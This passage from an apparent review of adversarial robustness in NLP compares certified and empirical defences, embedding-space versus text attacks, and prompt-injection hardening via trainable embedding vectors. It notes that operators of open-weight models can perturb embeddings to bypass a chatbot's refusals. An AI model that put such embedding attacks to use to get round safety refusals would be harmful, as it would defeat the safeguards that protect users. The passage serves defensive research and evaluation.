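A certificate of this kind needs no synonym list, since it covers any two replacements. This is also a weakness, because some replacements change the meaning. If the certificate covered one replacement in "dessert was good", it would guarantee that the classifier also calls "dessert was bad" favourable. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the masking defence RanMASK lowered accuracy on unaltered news from 94.5% to 91.7% when it hid 90% of the words.

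Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, return to bounding the network itself. HotFlip's estimate drops the part of the change that grows with the square of the distance. S-GBT bounds that part too, by limiting each entry of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. In its general form, such a bound on the change in an output f is

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ Σ_i |g_i|·|d_i| + ½ · Σ_ij H_ij·|d_i|·|d_j|,

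where g is the gradient at x, d is the change in the embeddings and H_ij is the largest size of a second derivative in the region. Training that keeps both terms small improved certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods. The guarantee still concerns word substitution, so longer edits remain outside it.

### Do the two kinds of robustness move together?

Correlating robustness to embedding attacks with robustness to text attacks would require the accuracy of many models under both, at stated budgets. The available comparisons are narrower. Jia and colleagues found that adding random synonym swaps to the training data raised accuracy under GeneticAttack by 27 points but IBP-certified accuracy by only 0.2 points. The certificate, which is computed over a region of embedding space, therefore reflected almost none of the improvement. The IBP bound may be too loose to show it, and an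 actual embedding attack might have shown more.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic attacks that take little compute protects against realistic ones. For text, their unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words, so the experiment does not test embedding perturbations. A proofreading program caught 87.4% of the DeepWordBug texts that fooled the classifier, compared with 7.3% for TextFooler, the realistic attack. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one epoch on unaltered texts and four on attacked texts. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

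| Texts | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review snippets | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on misspelled texts helped a little, and using four times as many did not close the gap. In the network's last hidden layer, misspellings and the realistic attack, TextFooler, moved texts in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. But for favourable film reviews, TextFooler's texts were 72% more spread out, so the misspelled texts covered only part of the region that TextFooler's texts occupied.

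The same study applied PGD to the detection of botnets, networks of hijacked computers. PGD perturbed numerical features of network traffic while ignoring the rules that link them, such as the minimum size of a packet. None of the resulting examples could occur in reality, yet training on them raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0% to 100% on one dataset. In malware detection, training on unrealistic examples helped little or not at all. The botnet result is encouraging for embedding perturbations, although words, unlike many traffic features, cannot change by small amounts.

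In their prompt-injection experiments, Chen and colleagues perturbed embeddings by inserting ten trainable vectors into each injected instruction. They optimized the vectors for five or ten steps to make the model obey, then trained the model to resist. After this training, fixed text attacks succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on ordinary text injections. Ten steps gave better protection than five, but with the vectors placed between sentences, they also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, from 45.2% to 25.9%. The most protective embedding training therefore damaged the model and still protected it slightly less than training on plain text did.

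### Who can supply embeddings

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes white-box attackers as having access to the model's parameters and modifying the word embeddings of the input. However, an attacker who knows the parameters but uses the model through a text interface can only submit text and cannot change the embeddings directly.

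Someone who runs an open-weight model can overwrite its embeddings before they reach the next layer. This is hardly a threat to a review classifier, because that person could just as easily change the predicted label. It matters more for a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, since the person running it may want to bypass its refusals. An embedding attack is practical in that case without rounding the perturbed embeddings to those of real tokens, although the same person could also retrain the weights.

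Other systems fall between these cases. If a service accepts embeddings computed on the user's device, a modified program could send it any vector. If a model also takes images as input, a user can shift the vectors computed from an image by slightly changing its pixels.

Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows the user's request and the format in which the model receives it, but has no access to the weights. They justify this partly by arguing that gradient-based attacks produce unreadable strings that a filter can catch. Under these assumptions, accuracy on perturbed embeddings can serve as a diagnostic or a training signal, but it does not measure anything the attacker can do.

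### What a paper has to state

Accuracy under an embedding attack can be interpreted only if the paper states:

- where the perturbation enters the network, which tokens it may move, and whether the budget applies to each token or to the whole text;
- how the budget compares with distances between words in the same embeddings, since rescaling can make any raw budget look large or small;
- the number and size of the steps, the restarts and the loss, and whether the result is an upper bound from an attack or a lower bound from a proof.

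A paper that also draws a conclusion about text has to state which edits the attacker may make, what share of those edits the region in embedding space covers, and whether the defender knew the attacker's synonym list. It should report accuracy on the unaltered texts and under a text attack, whether readers still give the altered texts their original labels, and who is assumed to supply the input.

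The 74.2% figure from Jia and colleagues meets most of these demands. It is a lower bound on accuracy over 1,000 IMDB reviews for every combination of substitutes from a defined list, and they also report accuracy on unaltered reviews and under a text attack. The evidence that the substitutions preserve the reviews' labels is weaker. Jia and colleagues based their lists on GeneticAttack and rely on an earlier human evaluation of that attack, but raters in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* later gave its texts low scores for preserving meaning.
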